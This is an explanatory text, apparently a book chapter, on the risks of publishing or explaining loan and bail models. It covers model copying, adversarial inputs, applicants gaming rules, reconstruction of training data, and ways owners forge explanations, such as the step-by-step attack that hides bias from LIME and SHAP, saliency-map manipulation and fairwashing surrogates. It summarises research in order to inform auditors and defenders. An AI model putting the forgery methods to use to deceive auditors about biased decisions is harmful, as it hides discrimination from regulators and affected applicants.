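When ε is small, the explanations look almost the same whether or not any particular person's record was in the data. This protects the borrowers whose histories the bank used, but not necessarily the model. If a model trained on a million loan histories has an income threshold of 5,000, removing one history would barely move it. The bank could therefore publish a figure very close to 5,000 and still satisfy the definition, which would give a copier nearly the exact threshold.

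Query limits work better for lenders than for online prediction services, because lenders usually check who is applying. If the bank lets each person apply three times a year, a copier who needs 35 applications has to find twelve people to submit them. But a rival could instead collect refusal letters from real applicants. Oksuz and colleagues point out that limiting queries is not the main defence against explanations obtained from other people. Even padded letters would help the rival, who could compare them to find the conditions they share.

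A bank can also look for suspicious applications. Someone who finds the savings threshold by repeatedly halving the range submits about ten applications that differ only in savings, which would be easy to spot. But the copier can disguise the pattern by changing details that don't affect the decision, such as replacing one low age with another. An honest applicant who tries several different figures might also look just as suspicious.

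A watermark can help prove that a model was copied, but it doesn't prevent copying. The owner builds a few odd decisions into the model and checks whether a suspected copy makes them too. The version of the loan tree that approves one low-earning 43-year-old already has such a watermark. A rival's tree would be unlikely to make the same exception by coincidence.

However, a copier who works from decisions alone would almost certainly miss that exception, so the copy would carry no watermark. The bank could widen the exception to make a copier likely to encounter it, but it would then make more bad loans. A readable model also has few places to hide an odd branch, and a thief who saw one could delete it. If the bank did plant a watermark, it would do better to use approvals than refusals, because a refused applicant is entitled to a true reason, which could reveal the watermark.

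## What can someone do with the whole model in hand?

A thief who gets past a lender's defences against copying can run the model as often as they like without querying the lender, just as anyone could if the lender had published it. If the lender publishes the model, it knows that applicants have the rule and can plan for that, but it may never notice a theft.

### The case for publishing

Publishing a model removes the motive to steal it, but Rudin argues for publication more because it helps people find errors. Typing mistakes in the 130 or more inputs to COMPAS, a secret score used by courts, have sometimes determined bail decisions. Rudin points out that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. For 130 independent entries, the figure is 73%. The short rule list for the same Florida data needs only age, sex and prior offences, so at the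 same error rate about 3% of cases would contain a mistake, and a defendant could quickly check all three entries.

Secrecy also hides what a model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know that COMPAS omits it.

The main objection is that companies charge for predictions, and Rudin concedes that a readable model could wipe out their profits. The software and data behind the Florida rule list are public, and the program finds the best list in under a minute, which leaves little to sell. BreezoMeter's secret model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities during California's 2018 wildfires, when several other models rated it dangerous. Outsiders can't find out what went wrong, but the company might never have developed the technology if it had been required to publish its models.

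Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, and paying developers a lump sum instead of licence fees. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The stronger proposal suits courts better than banks, because a court system loses nothing when other courts use its model, while a bank that publishes its model helps its competitors.

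### Finding an application that works

Someone with a copy of the model can use it to find an input that gets the answer they want, then submit only that input to the real system. The bank sees one ordinary application. Query limits and checks for repeated similar applications don't help at this stage, because the search happens on the copy.

For a neural network, the search requires software that makes many small changes to the input and keeps those that move the output toward the desired result. The 22-year-old only has to read down one branch of the loan tree to see that they need savings of 5,000.

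An input that fools an imperfect copy may not fool the original. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a simple limit on the difference. For two models *f* and *g* and a set of manipulated inputs, let *L* be a model's error rate on those inputs and *H* the share of them on which the models disagree. Then

$$|L(f)-L(g)| \le H(f,g).$$

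If the manipulated applications fool the copy 90% of the time, and the bank's model disagrees with the copy on 5% of them, they will fool the bank's model at least 85% of the time.

But copiers usually measure agreement on ordinary inputs. Manipulated inputs tend to lie just past a threshold, where a copy is most likely to be wrong. A copy of the loan tree that puts the savings threshold at 4,900 agrees with the bank on almost every applicant, but the bank will reject a 22-year-old who relies on it and claims exactly 4,900. Claiming 6,000 would have worked, so an attacker can reduce this risk by aiming well above the copy's threshold.

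Hsu and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between decision trees. For each of six datasets, they prepared inputs to fool the best tree and tried them on between 100,000 and 1.5 million other trees that were nearly as good. The more a tree's ordinary decisions differed from those of the attacked tree, the better it tended to resist. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on four datasets and weaker on the other two. A good stolen copy makes nearly the same decisions as the original, so attacks prepared on the copy are likely to work on the original too.

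Hsu and colleagues also attacked ten image classifiers that identify concepts in a picture and then use them to name its class. Accuracy fell from 97% to 44% for the targeted classifier and to 62% for the other nine. The other nine lost about two-thirds as much accuracy as the target, though Hsu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer. All ten shared the same underlying image network, which probably helped the attack transfer.

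A human reviewer might catch a manipulated input. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano point out in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) that the usual attacks assume people see only the input. Someone who also sees the decision and its explanation may notice that they don't fit the input. But an explanation can also help convince an expert that a wrong decision is right. If an applicant falsely claims savings of 5,000, the loan tree gives a true explanation, "approved because savings are at least 5,000", and a loan officer has no reason to object without checking the bank statement.

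### How few changes it takes

Hsu and colleagues prove that very few changes are enough to fool a short rule list. The loan tree makes the same decisions as this list, which the bank reads from the top until a rule applies:

1. Income below 5,000: deny.
2. Aged 25 or over: approve.
3. Savings of at least 5,000: approve.
4. Everyone else: deny.

The theorem covers lists with yes-or-no conditions in which the first rule denies and each rule gives the answer that is right for most of the people it catches. Let *l* be the largest number of conditions in any rule, and *I* the position of the first rule that approves. An attacker who can change up to *l* + *I* − 1 features in each person's record can raise the error rate by at least

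$$\frac{n_+-\bar n_+}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of people, *n*₊ is the number who deserve approval, and *n̄*₊ is how many of those the rules before *I* catch. If every rule has a single condition, one change per person is enough.

Each rule in the loan list has only one condition. Suppose 55 of 100 applicants would repay, and 10 of those 55 earn less than 5,000. An attacker who can make one change per record can then add at least 45 percentage points to the bank's error rate. Everyone who gets past the first rule is at most one change away from a wrong decision, because the attacker can lower the income of someone who would repay or raise the age of someone who wouldn't.

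Hsu and colleagues also tried single changes on small, near-optimal trees for the COMPAS data and two credit datasets. All but one tree lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy.

These figures overstate the risk to a lender. Part of the damage comes from getting good applicants refused, which no applicant would want for themselves. The theorem also counts any change to a yes-or-no condition as one step, so raising an income from 1,000 to 5,000 counts the same as raising it from 4,990 to 5,000. The theorem doesn't show that black boxes are any safer, and the image classifiers lost more than half their accuracy after slight changes to the pixels. But only a readable model lets an attacker find the right change without any software.

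### Gaming the rule and meeting it honestly

Many applicants who know the rule will change their behaviour, not just their paperwork. Strategic classification is the field that studies this. In its standard model, the decision-maker announces a rule, and people then alter their features, within limits, to get a favourable decision. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) traces it to 2016 work by Moritz Hardt and others.

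A bank that expects applicants to inflate their savings can raise its threshold. Suppose people with at least 5,000 in savings usually repay, and anyone can borrow another 1,000 from a friend for a day. If the bank announces a threshold of 5,000, people with only 4,000 of their own will qualify. If it announces 6,000, only people with at least 5,000 of their own can qualify, so the bank's decisions are right again. But an applicant with 5,500 now has to borrow 500 to qualify, and one who is too honest to do so is denied the loan.

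Some responses to a rule are harmless. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use "gaming" only for socially undesirable behaviour that gets people results they don't merit. Saving another 2,000 isn't gaming if it makes the 22-year-old more likely to repay, and neither is using knowledge of the rule to avoid an unjustified refusal.

Rudin uses this distinction to answer the claim that secrecy prevents gaming. Rudin argues that if people can game a system, its designers probably chose poor measures, and that improving a credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. That is a good design aim, but it doesn't address the applicant's incentives. Savings may help people repay, but borrowing 2,000 for a day is much easier than saving it. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites earlier results showing that when cheating is easier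 than honest effort, a decision-maker can't get people to improve without outside help such as subsidies.

A lender can at least design its rule to account for applicants' real improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) does this by estimating how changes in people's features affect their outcomes. On four of five datasets, its rules led to more real improvement than those from a standard strategic method. If a lender can't learn whether extra savings make people more likely to repay, the paper's analysis favours planning only for gaming.

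### Does keeping the rule secret help?

Secrecy can make a rule less accurate. Suppose the bank keeps its threshold of 6,000 but stops announcing it. An applicant with 5,000 no longer knows to borrow the extra 1,000, so the bank refuses someone who would have repaid. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting difference in prediction error the price of opacity. They give a condition under which secrecy always increases the error, and recommend transparency when that condition holds.

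The bank could make its threshold of 5,000 secret again, but applicants may learn about it from past decisions. Shao and colleagues consider people who know only the bank's earlier rules and respond to a weighted average of them. A number γ between 0 and 1 describes how slowly people forget old rules. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the bank's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is the number of different applications that people could alter to look like the same one.

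These are worst-case results for a bank that keeps revising its rule, and they assume that some rule would make no mistakes if everyone knew it. They show that hiding a rule can lead to more mistakes, but not that a real lender would make fewer by publishing its rule.

Cofone and Strandburg give another reason to be sceptical of secrecy. A lender can cite gaming as an excuse to hide a biased or careless design. They would first require the lender to disclose its error rates for different groups, because that doesn't help anyone game the rule. If the rates showed suspicious patterns, the lender would have to justify itself or disclose more.

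### Features that are hard to game

A published rule holds up best when its features are expensive to fake and an honest change in them makes the person a better risk. How the bank measures a feature can matter as much as which feature it picks:

| Feature | Easiest way to game it | Harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on the day of application | Borrow from a friend | Average balance over the past year |
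| Income stated on the form | Lie | Income in tax records |
| Age stated on the form | Lie | Age on an identity document |

The Florida rule list does well by this standard. Defendants can't change their age or erase prior offences from court records, so the main way to get a better prediction in future is to stay out of trouble. Publishing the list would therefore lead to very little gaming, and the theorem about single changes hardly matters because defendants can't make those changes. The drawback is that people already classified as a risk can change their classification only by getting older.

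A lender needs features that people can improve, so it has to accept some gaming. Slow-moving figures that a third party records, such as a year of bank balances, are probably the best compromise.

### What a published tree reveals about the people behind it

Publishing a model can also expose the borrowers whose records trained it. Common software stores the number of training cases that reached each leaf. If the bank publishes those numbers, and the leaf for applicants under 25 with incomes of at least 5,000 and savings below 5,000 has a count of 40, readers learn that the data contain 40 such people.

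Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, measure this kind of leak in bits. Picking out one of the 80 million possible applications takes about 26.3 bits. Knowing that a borrower reached the low-income leaf halves the possibilities, which removes one bit, or 4% of the uncertainty. The leaf for young applicants without savings leaves only 1.75 million possibilities and removes 21%. For a whole tree, the share of uncertainty that remains is

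$$\frac{\sum_j C_j\log_2 N_j}{n\log_2 N},$$

where *C<sub>j</sub>* of the *n* borrowers reached leaf *j*, *N<sub>j</sub>* possible applications lead there, and *N* is the total number of possible applications. The formula treats all applications as equally likely, so someone who knows more about the population could narrow things down further.

On US census data, rule lists of up to ten rules removed about 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people and more than 40% of the uncertainty about the most exposed. People at the end of a long path lose the most privacy because they have passed through the most tests. At the same accuracy, models from algorithms that search for the best tree or list leaked less than models built one split at a time, which tend to contain unnecessary splits.

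A small tree without the counts reveals very little. Hsu and colleagues prove that a tree with *l* leaves and *d* yes-or-no features carries at most on the order of *l* log *d* bits of information about its entire training set. The proof counts the possible trees. With four leaves and 20 features, there are 5 shapes, at most 40 choices for each of three splits, and 2 possible answers at each leaf:

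$$5\times 40^3\times 2^4 = 5.12\text{ million},$$

or about 22 bits. Recording 20 yes-or-no answers and an outcome for just one borrower takes 21. This limit doesn't cover the number of cases at each leaf, so a bank that publishes its tree should remove those numbers first.

Random forests leak far more about their training data. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) used a solver to search for a dataset that matches the counts from every tree in a forest. They trained forests on samples of 100 people from three datasets, including COMPAS and credit-card defaults, after converting every feature to yes-or-no answers. When each tree was trained on all 100 people, the solver recovered the whole training set from the deepest forests without error. For forests of 100 trees, it took 100 to 200 seconds on average.

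By default, forest software trains each tree on a random resample of the data, in which some people appear several times and others not at all. The attacker then has to guess how often each person appears, but the attack still recovered most of the data. A forest is therefore more dangerous to publish with its counts than a short tree, even though nobody can read the forest.

Training a forest with differential privacy only partly protects its training data. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) adapts the reconstruction attack to such forests. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), meaningful privacy guarantees make reconstruction less successful but stop the leaks completely only when the forest's predictions are nearly useless.

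### Keeping several models in rotation

A bank that notices people exploiting its decision tree could switch to another tree with similar accuracy. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness, and it requires no retraining if the bank has kept the alternatives. It works best when the replacement makes noticeably different decisions. Attackers can prepare inputs against several trees at once, but in tests with up to ten trees, the attacks did less damage to each tree as the number of targets grew.

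But the training data is at greater risk if outsiders see the alternatives. Hsu and colleagues ran the forest attack on groups of up to 200 near-optimal trees trained on data from 100 people. Larger groups revealed more of the data, as did groups of less similar trees. For each point by which the attacker's reconstruction of the training data improved, disclosing more trees raised accuracy under attack by about two points on the COMPAS data and about one on the FICO data.

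Those gains are based on the accuracy of whichever tree in the group resisted best, so they assume the bank can tell which tree to switch to. A bank that rotated its trees without knowing which one resisted best would gain less.

Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a varied set of models in-house and limiting how many outsiders see. This protects the training data but makes publishing a model much less useful. For example, a 22-year-old who spends a year saving another 2,000 to meet the published threshold may find that the bank has switched to a decision tree with different requirements.

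## How are explanations of black-box models forged?

A model's owner can hide the real reasons for its decisions by rigging the model so that unaltered explanation software gives wrong explanations, or by showing people an imitation of the model that leaves those reasons out. Often the owner needs to do neither, because standard methods already produce enough different explanations for the owner to pick a convenient one.

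### Fooling LIME and SHAP

Many of the altered cases that LIME and SHAP send to a model look nothing like real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model's owner can exploit this even when a regulator runs the explanation software.

Suppose a bank secretly refuses everyone under 25, and a regulator plans to test its model with LIME. The bank prepares as follows:

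1. It collects past applications and labels them "real".
2. It runs LIME's own sampling procedure on each application and labels the results "artificial".
3. It trains an ordinary classifier, the detector, to tell the two apart.
4. It sends inputs that look real to the biased model, and all others to a harmless model that considers only savings.

If *f* is the biased model and ψ the harmless one, the regulator is testing this combination:

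$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The regulator uses LIME to find out why the bank refused the 22-year-old. LIME adds random noise to each figure, so it queries the bank's system about people aged 22.7 with savings of 3,041.38. Because real forms never contain such numbers, the system sends these queries to the harmless model. That model's decisions change with savings but never with age. LIME, working as designed, therefore falsely attributes the refusal to savings.

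SHAP's inputs are harder to spot because each value it swaps in is realistic on its own, even if the combination is not. For example, an input might describe a 22-year-old who has spent 20 years in the same job.

Slack and colleagues tested extreme cases, in which the biased model used a single sensitive feature and nothing else. The harmless model used either a meaningless feature that they had added to the data or, for the credit data, the size of the loan payments relative to income. They counted how often the sensitive feature lost its place as the most important one:

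| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Real cases still decided as the biased model would (LIME attack / SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 100% / 91% |
| Crime rates in 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 100% / 75% |
| German credit, 1,000 applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 100% / 80% |

The last column shows that fooling SHAP made the combined model match the biased one less closely. The two differ only when the detector mistakes a real case for an artificial one, which happened in up to a quarter of cases. The attack also worked less often against SHAP when the harmless model used two features instead of one, succeeding on 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one, which tends to spread the credit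 over several features, including race.

The attack works better when its detector is more accurate. Slack and colleagues built detectors of varying quality for the COMPAS data and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if the detector misses artificial inputs or raises false alarms. With a poor detector, LIME and SHAP both correctly named race as the most important feature. SHAP began to fail at a score of about 0.45 and got worse gradually. LIME remained correct at higher scores than SHAP did, but failed almost completely once the score passed 0.8.

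A regulator can therefore defend against the attack by sampling inputs so similar to real applications that the detector can't tell them apart. Keeping the explanation method secret also helps, because a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then tried multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined explanations stayed more than 80% accurate until the detector's score reached about 0.75, after which their accuracy declined more gradually than that of LIME's explanations. But they used detectors designed for LIME or SHAP alone, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. A forger could also hide race from the combined explanation by getting either method to give it a value of zero, because the product would then be zero too.

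A much simpler check would have caught these particular models. The biased COMPAS model predicted reoffending for every African-American defendant and for nobody else, so a table of its predictions by race would have exposed the bias without any explanation software. The attack is more worrying when the bias is too slight, or too closely tied to legitimate factors, to stand out in such a table.

### Changing the explanation inside a neural network

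Explanations of image classifiers are often saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most. The usual methods calculate these maps from the network's gradients or from signals passed backwards through its layers, so they don't send the network any unusual pictures that a detector could catch. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) found in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that an owner can still alter the maps by training the network a little more.

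Ordinary training reduces a network's classification error. Heo and colleagues added a penalty for producing the wrong map:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the desired map}$$

A larger λ puts more weight on the map and less on the predictions. One desired map highlighted the edge of every picture, whatever it showed. Another swapped the explanations for two classes, so that in a picture of an elephant and a fire engine, the map for "elephant" pointed to the fire engine.

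Heo and colleagues tried this on three standard networks that recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The networks originally classified 72% to 76% of pictures correctly, and the manipulation lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. When it targeted Grad-CAM, a popular mapping method, the maps highlighted the edge for 82% to 97% of 10,000 pictures, depending on the network. Swapping was less reliable. When it targeted another mapping method, it worked on about 95% of test pictures for one network but almost never for another. The manipulation sometimes also changed maps from methods it had not targeted.

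Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed which parts of the picture the networks used, which would have made the new maps accurate. They altered pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured how far the prediction fell. The original map predicted the manipulated network's behaviour as well as it had predicted the original network's, while the new map did worse than a random order. The new map was therefore false, because the manipulated network was still using the same parts of the picture.

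An auditor might be able to use that check to catch a false map, since the check needs only the map and the network's predictions. But pictures with altered pixels are unnatural, so an owner could in principle add a detector for them, as in the attack on LIME.

### Why the explanation is free to change

Training determines how a model behaves on data like the training data, but it does little to constrain the model's behavior on inputs that never occur, which explanation methods often depend on. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a bank that scores applicants on gender and income. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a similar scale. Gender has a weight of 0.9 and income 0.1, so the score depends mostly on gender, and a gradient explanation shows this immediately.

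The bank now adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. If everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights on gender, income and taxes become

$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000\,(0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000).$$

The explanation now shows income and taxes as the important factors and gender as negligible. The gradient shows what would happen if income rose while taxes stayed the same. This is impossible for a real applicant, so the bank could choose that result freely.

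Images give a forger far more room. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Anders and colleagues suppose that the data have *d* independent directions of variation in a space of *D* input features. They prove that for any model and any target explanation *h<sup>t</sup>*, another model exists that makes the same predictions on the data and whose explanation *h* satisfies

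$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(h_i-h_i^t)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}.$$

They scale the explanations so that the left side can't exceed 1. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, the forged explanation could come within 20/784, or about 0.03, of any explanation the forger chose. The proof covers gradients and two related methods. It shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will find it.

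Anders and colleagues used training to manipulate networks on three image datasets so that the explanation of every picture resembled the number 42. The explanations scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical, and the networks' accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

Because of this geometry, an auditor can counter the manipulation by measuring only changes that could happen to real data. In the bank's case, raising income by 1 also raises taxes by 0.4. The manipulated score then changes by 400.1 − 400 = 0.1, the same as the original score, and gender again dominates the explanation. For images, an auditor first has to estimate which changes are realistic. Anders and colleagues did this from similar pictures in the training set or with a second neural network, and on one set of small colour photographs the estimation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Training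 a network specifically to manipulate the corrected explanations was much less successful.

SmoothGrad, the averaging method described earlier, was also much harder to fool in Heo and colleagues' experiments. To get a convincing false map, they had to lower the network's top-five accuracy (how often the right answer is among its five best guesses) by around 10%.

In their recent survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. Anders and colleagues proved a narrower result about particular methods, and they proposed a method that resists the manipulation. Popoola and Sheppard separately argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups, because observational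 data cannot settle the question without assumptions about cause and effect. That argument would apply even if nobody were trying to deceive.

### Presenting a fairer imitation

An owner who supplies the explanation can forge it without changing the black-box model. One way to fairwash a model, or make it look fairer than it is, is to present a readable surrogate as its explanation. This works because the surrogate can agree with the original on almost every input and still treat groups differently than the original does.

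Suppose a bank's black box approves 30 of 50 older applicants and 20 of 50 younger ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that approves two fewer older applicants and three more younger ones has approval rates of 56% and 46%, a gap of only 10 points, yet it disagrees with the black box on just 5 of the 100 applicants. An auditor who hears that the surrogate has 95% fidelity may reasonably conclude that it describes the black box well, even though it shows only half of the gap the auditor cares about.

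Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search in 2019 with a program called LaundryML. It labels a group of complainants with the black box's decisions, then looks for rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement} + \beta\times\text{unfairness} + \lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the black box give different predictions. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions, and a higher β puts more weight on reducing it. The program produces many lists, so the owner can pick whichever looks best.

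In their tests the black boxes were random forests. They kept lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest and chose the one with the highest fidelity:

| Data | Groups | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census incomes | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending in Florida | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

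An auditing program that ranks features by importance put gender second for the census forest and last for its surrogate. The Florida forgery is less convincing because the rule list contradicts the black box for one defendant in four. A group of complainants who compared the list with their own results would quickly find people it doesn't fit.

Forging an explanation for one person is easier than forging one for everyone. For each of 2,634 women in the census data, Aïvodji and colleagues looked for a rule list that gave her the same result as the black box but treated men and women with similar records equally. With β at 0.9, they found a list with no measured unfairness for every woman. Each woman could apply her rules to herself and get the black box's result, but she could not tell that other people had received different rules.

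Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, extended the tests to four datasets, four kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. This time the surrogates were logistic regressions, and each was less than half as unfair as the black box it imitated:

| Data | Groups | Gap in the black boxes' positive predictions | Fidelity of the fairer surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
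| US census incomes | Men and women | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | Aged 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Credit-card defaults | Men and women | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

The credit-card result means little, because there was hardly any unfairness to hide. Fidelity was lowest on COMPAS, where there was the most unfairness to hide. But low fidelity gives an auditor only weak evidence of fairwashing, because surrogates trained without any attempt to look fair had only slightly higher fidelity than the fairwashed ones. It may just mean that the black box is hard to imitate.

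In 2021 Aïvodji and colleagues found that a surrogate made for one group of complainants had similar fidelity when it was applied to other people, or after the owner updated the black box. They concluded that a change in fidelity is not a dependable sign of fairwashing. They suggest measuring the risk instead, by finding the fairest and least fair surrogates that imitate the black box equally well. A wide gap in fairness between the two shows that the owner has plenty of choice among equally faithful surrogates, but doesn't prove that the owner abused it.

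### Do misleading explanations persuade people?

Law and criminal-justice experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust a biased bail model after seeing a misleading explanation of it as after seeing the model itself. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built the model from readable rules that used race and gender, so they could show it to some experts directly. For others, they treated it as a black box and produced a second set of rules to explain it. This set left out race and gender and included factors the experts expected to see, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

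Leaving a feature out of an explanation works when the remaining features carry the same information. If a defendant's race can be predicted from whether they own a home, pay rent and have been in jail, rules about those features can reproduce many of the decisions that the model based on race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it agrees with the model on every case.

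They also found that the experts' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. Experts who saw the real rules could object to them, which is some evidence for showing people the model. But the finding also suggests that an owner could win trust without forging anything, by replacing race with close substitutes in the model itself.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

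Bordt and colleagues argue that a model's owner rarely needs any of these attacks. A complicated model has no single correct post-hoc explanation, so someone has to choose one, and in a loan dispute the bank usually does. They identify four things the bank can vary: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data the method compares the applicant with.

The reference data can matter a great deal. The first row below is the earlier SHAP calculation for the 22-year-old, and the other two rows use different approved customers:

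| Reference customer | Age | Savings | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, income 9,000, savings 10,000 | −½ | −½ | 0 |
| Aged 23, income 9,000, savings 10,000 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Aged 40, income 9,000, savings 3,000 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

All three calculations are correct. The second compares the applicant with another young person, so age makes no difference and does not appear in the explanation. A bank could defend this choice by saying it is sensible to compare young people with each other.

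Bordt and colleagues found a similar freedom to choose between explanations in real data. Four methods of explaining the same prediction of one person's income differed on which feature mattered most. Counterfactual explanations gave even more choice. In the German credit data, which have 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each person.

The owner can also change the explanation by changing the model slightly. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient who got the same prediction from both.

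Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out bad explanation methods, such as one whose output barely depends on the model. But they see no way to decide which of the many reasonable methods is correct, because each measures something different. LIME measures how the prediction changes for inputs similar to the applicant's, and SHAP compares the applicant with other people. A regulator could require one method with fixed settings, which would remove much of the owner's choice but wouldn't make that method any more correct.

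### Detecting a cherry-picked counterfactual

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who was refused a loan. The lender told her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She got a raise, applied again two years later and was accepted. The explanation was true, but the lender had left out a simpler one, that she would have been accepted if she had been a man.

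They call an explanation cherry-picked if the lender's own ranking would have put another one first. This lender had said that it preferred explanations that change the fewest features, so it should have mentioned gender. The definition requires a ranking that the lender fixed beforehand. A lender that looks at the options first can choose a ranking to suit. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 could have received either of these explanations:

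| Change that would have led to approval | Features changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|
| Male, income €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Permanent job, income €26,000, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Fewest changes and smallest distance are both standard ways to rank explanations. If the lender says it prefers the fewest changes, it has to give the first explanation, but if it says it prefers the smallest distance, it can give the second and never mention gender.

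Hinns and colleagues then tested what an auditor could detect. They explained income predictions from census data using software that searches for counterfactuals at random, and discarded explanations that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationships. An auditor with the complete code and the random seeds, which make the software repeat the same search, could rerun everything. If the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, ten cases were enough to show that it didn't. If it claimed to minimise the number of changes, the first ten cases showed no discrepancy, but 8 of the first 100 did. At that rate, ten randomly chosen cases would show no discrepancy about 43% of the time, and fifty cases about 2% of the time.

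Without the seeds, the auditor can only check whether the explanations look worse than honest ones would. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other only non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. The ban on changing sensitive features had steered the random search away from pointless changes, so hiding gender sometimes made the explanations look better. Changing the seed often had a larger effect than the ban.

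People who have only the explanations can detect almost no forgeries unless the explanations contradict the type of model claimed. For example, a bank might say that it uses a linear model, while its letters show that an income above €50,000 helps men and hurts women. No linear model of income and gender could have produced those letters. A claim to use a simple model is therefore easier to disprove than a claim to use a complex one.

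Even a perfect rerun doesn't reveal what else the provider tried. It may have run a thousand seeds and disclosed only the one that gave the most favorable explanation. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the method, ranking and seeds in advance, preferably through common standards for a whole industry such as banking. This is probably also the most useful response to the ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe, since it takes the choice away from the party with a reason to abuse it.

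### When post-hoc explanations are still useful

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals are still useful when the provider and recipient of an explanation share an aim. When two methods disagree about a developer's own model, the developer can learn from the difference. Besides debugging, Bordt and colleagues count scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis as cooperative, since a company and the doctors who use its system both want it to work.

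Repeated contact can also discourage a provider from giving false explanations. A doctor who uses a system every day will notice if its explanations keep turning out wrong, and will lose trust in the company. An applicant refused by a bank usually gets one explanation and may never deal with the bank again, so the bank risks much less by misleading them.

An auditor with direct access to the model can detect some forgeries. The attack on LIME and SHAP needs a detector and a second model, and an auditor who reads the bank's code could find both. The auditor could also substitute 0.4 × income for taxes in the manipulated credit score to recover the original weights. A manipulated image network is harder to inspect, because the change is spread across its ordinary weights. Heo and colleagues found that adding small amounts of noise to those weights didn't expose the manipulation.

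An auditor with that much access may not need the explanations, though. Bordt and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a model freely can test its decisions directly. To find out whether the bank penalizes applicants for being young, a regulator can resubmit the 22-year-old's application with only the age changed, to 40. If the bank approves it, the regulator knows that age made the difference, whatever explanation the bank gives.

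## Can the explanations of a readable model be forged?

Nobody can forge an explanation for an applicant who has the whole readable model, knows that it made the decision, and can check the figures that went into it. Few applicants have all three. If an applicant has only a letter from the bank, the bank can lie about a short decision tree as easily as about a neural network.

### When the applicant has the model

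LIME and SHAP explanations can be forged because they are separate from the model and can differ from it. A published decision tree is itself the explanation, so if the bank blames savings alone, the 22-year-old can point to the tree's test for age.

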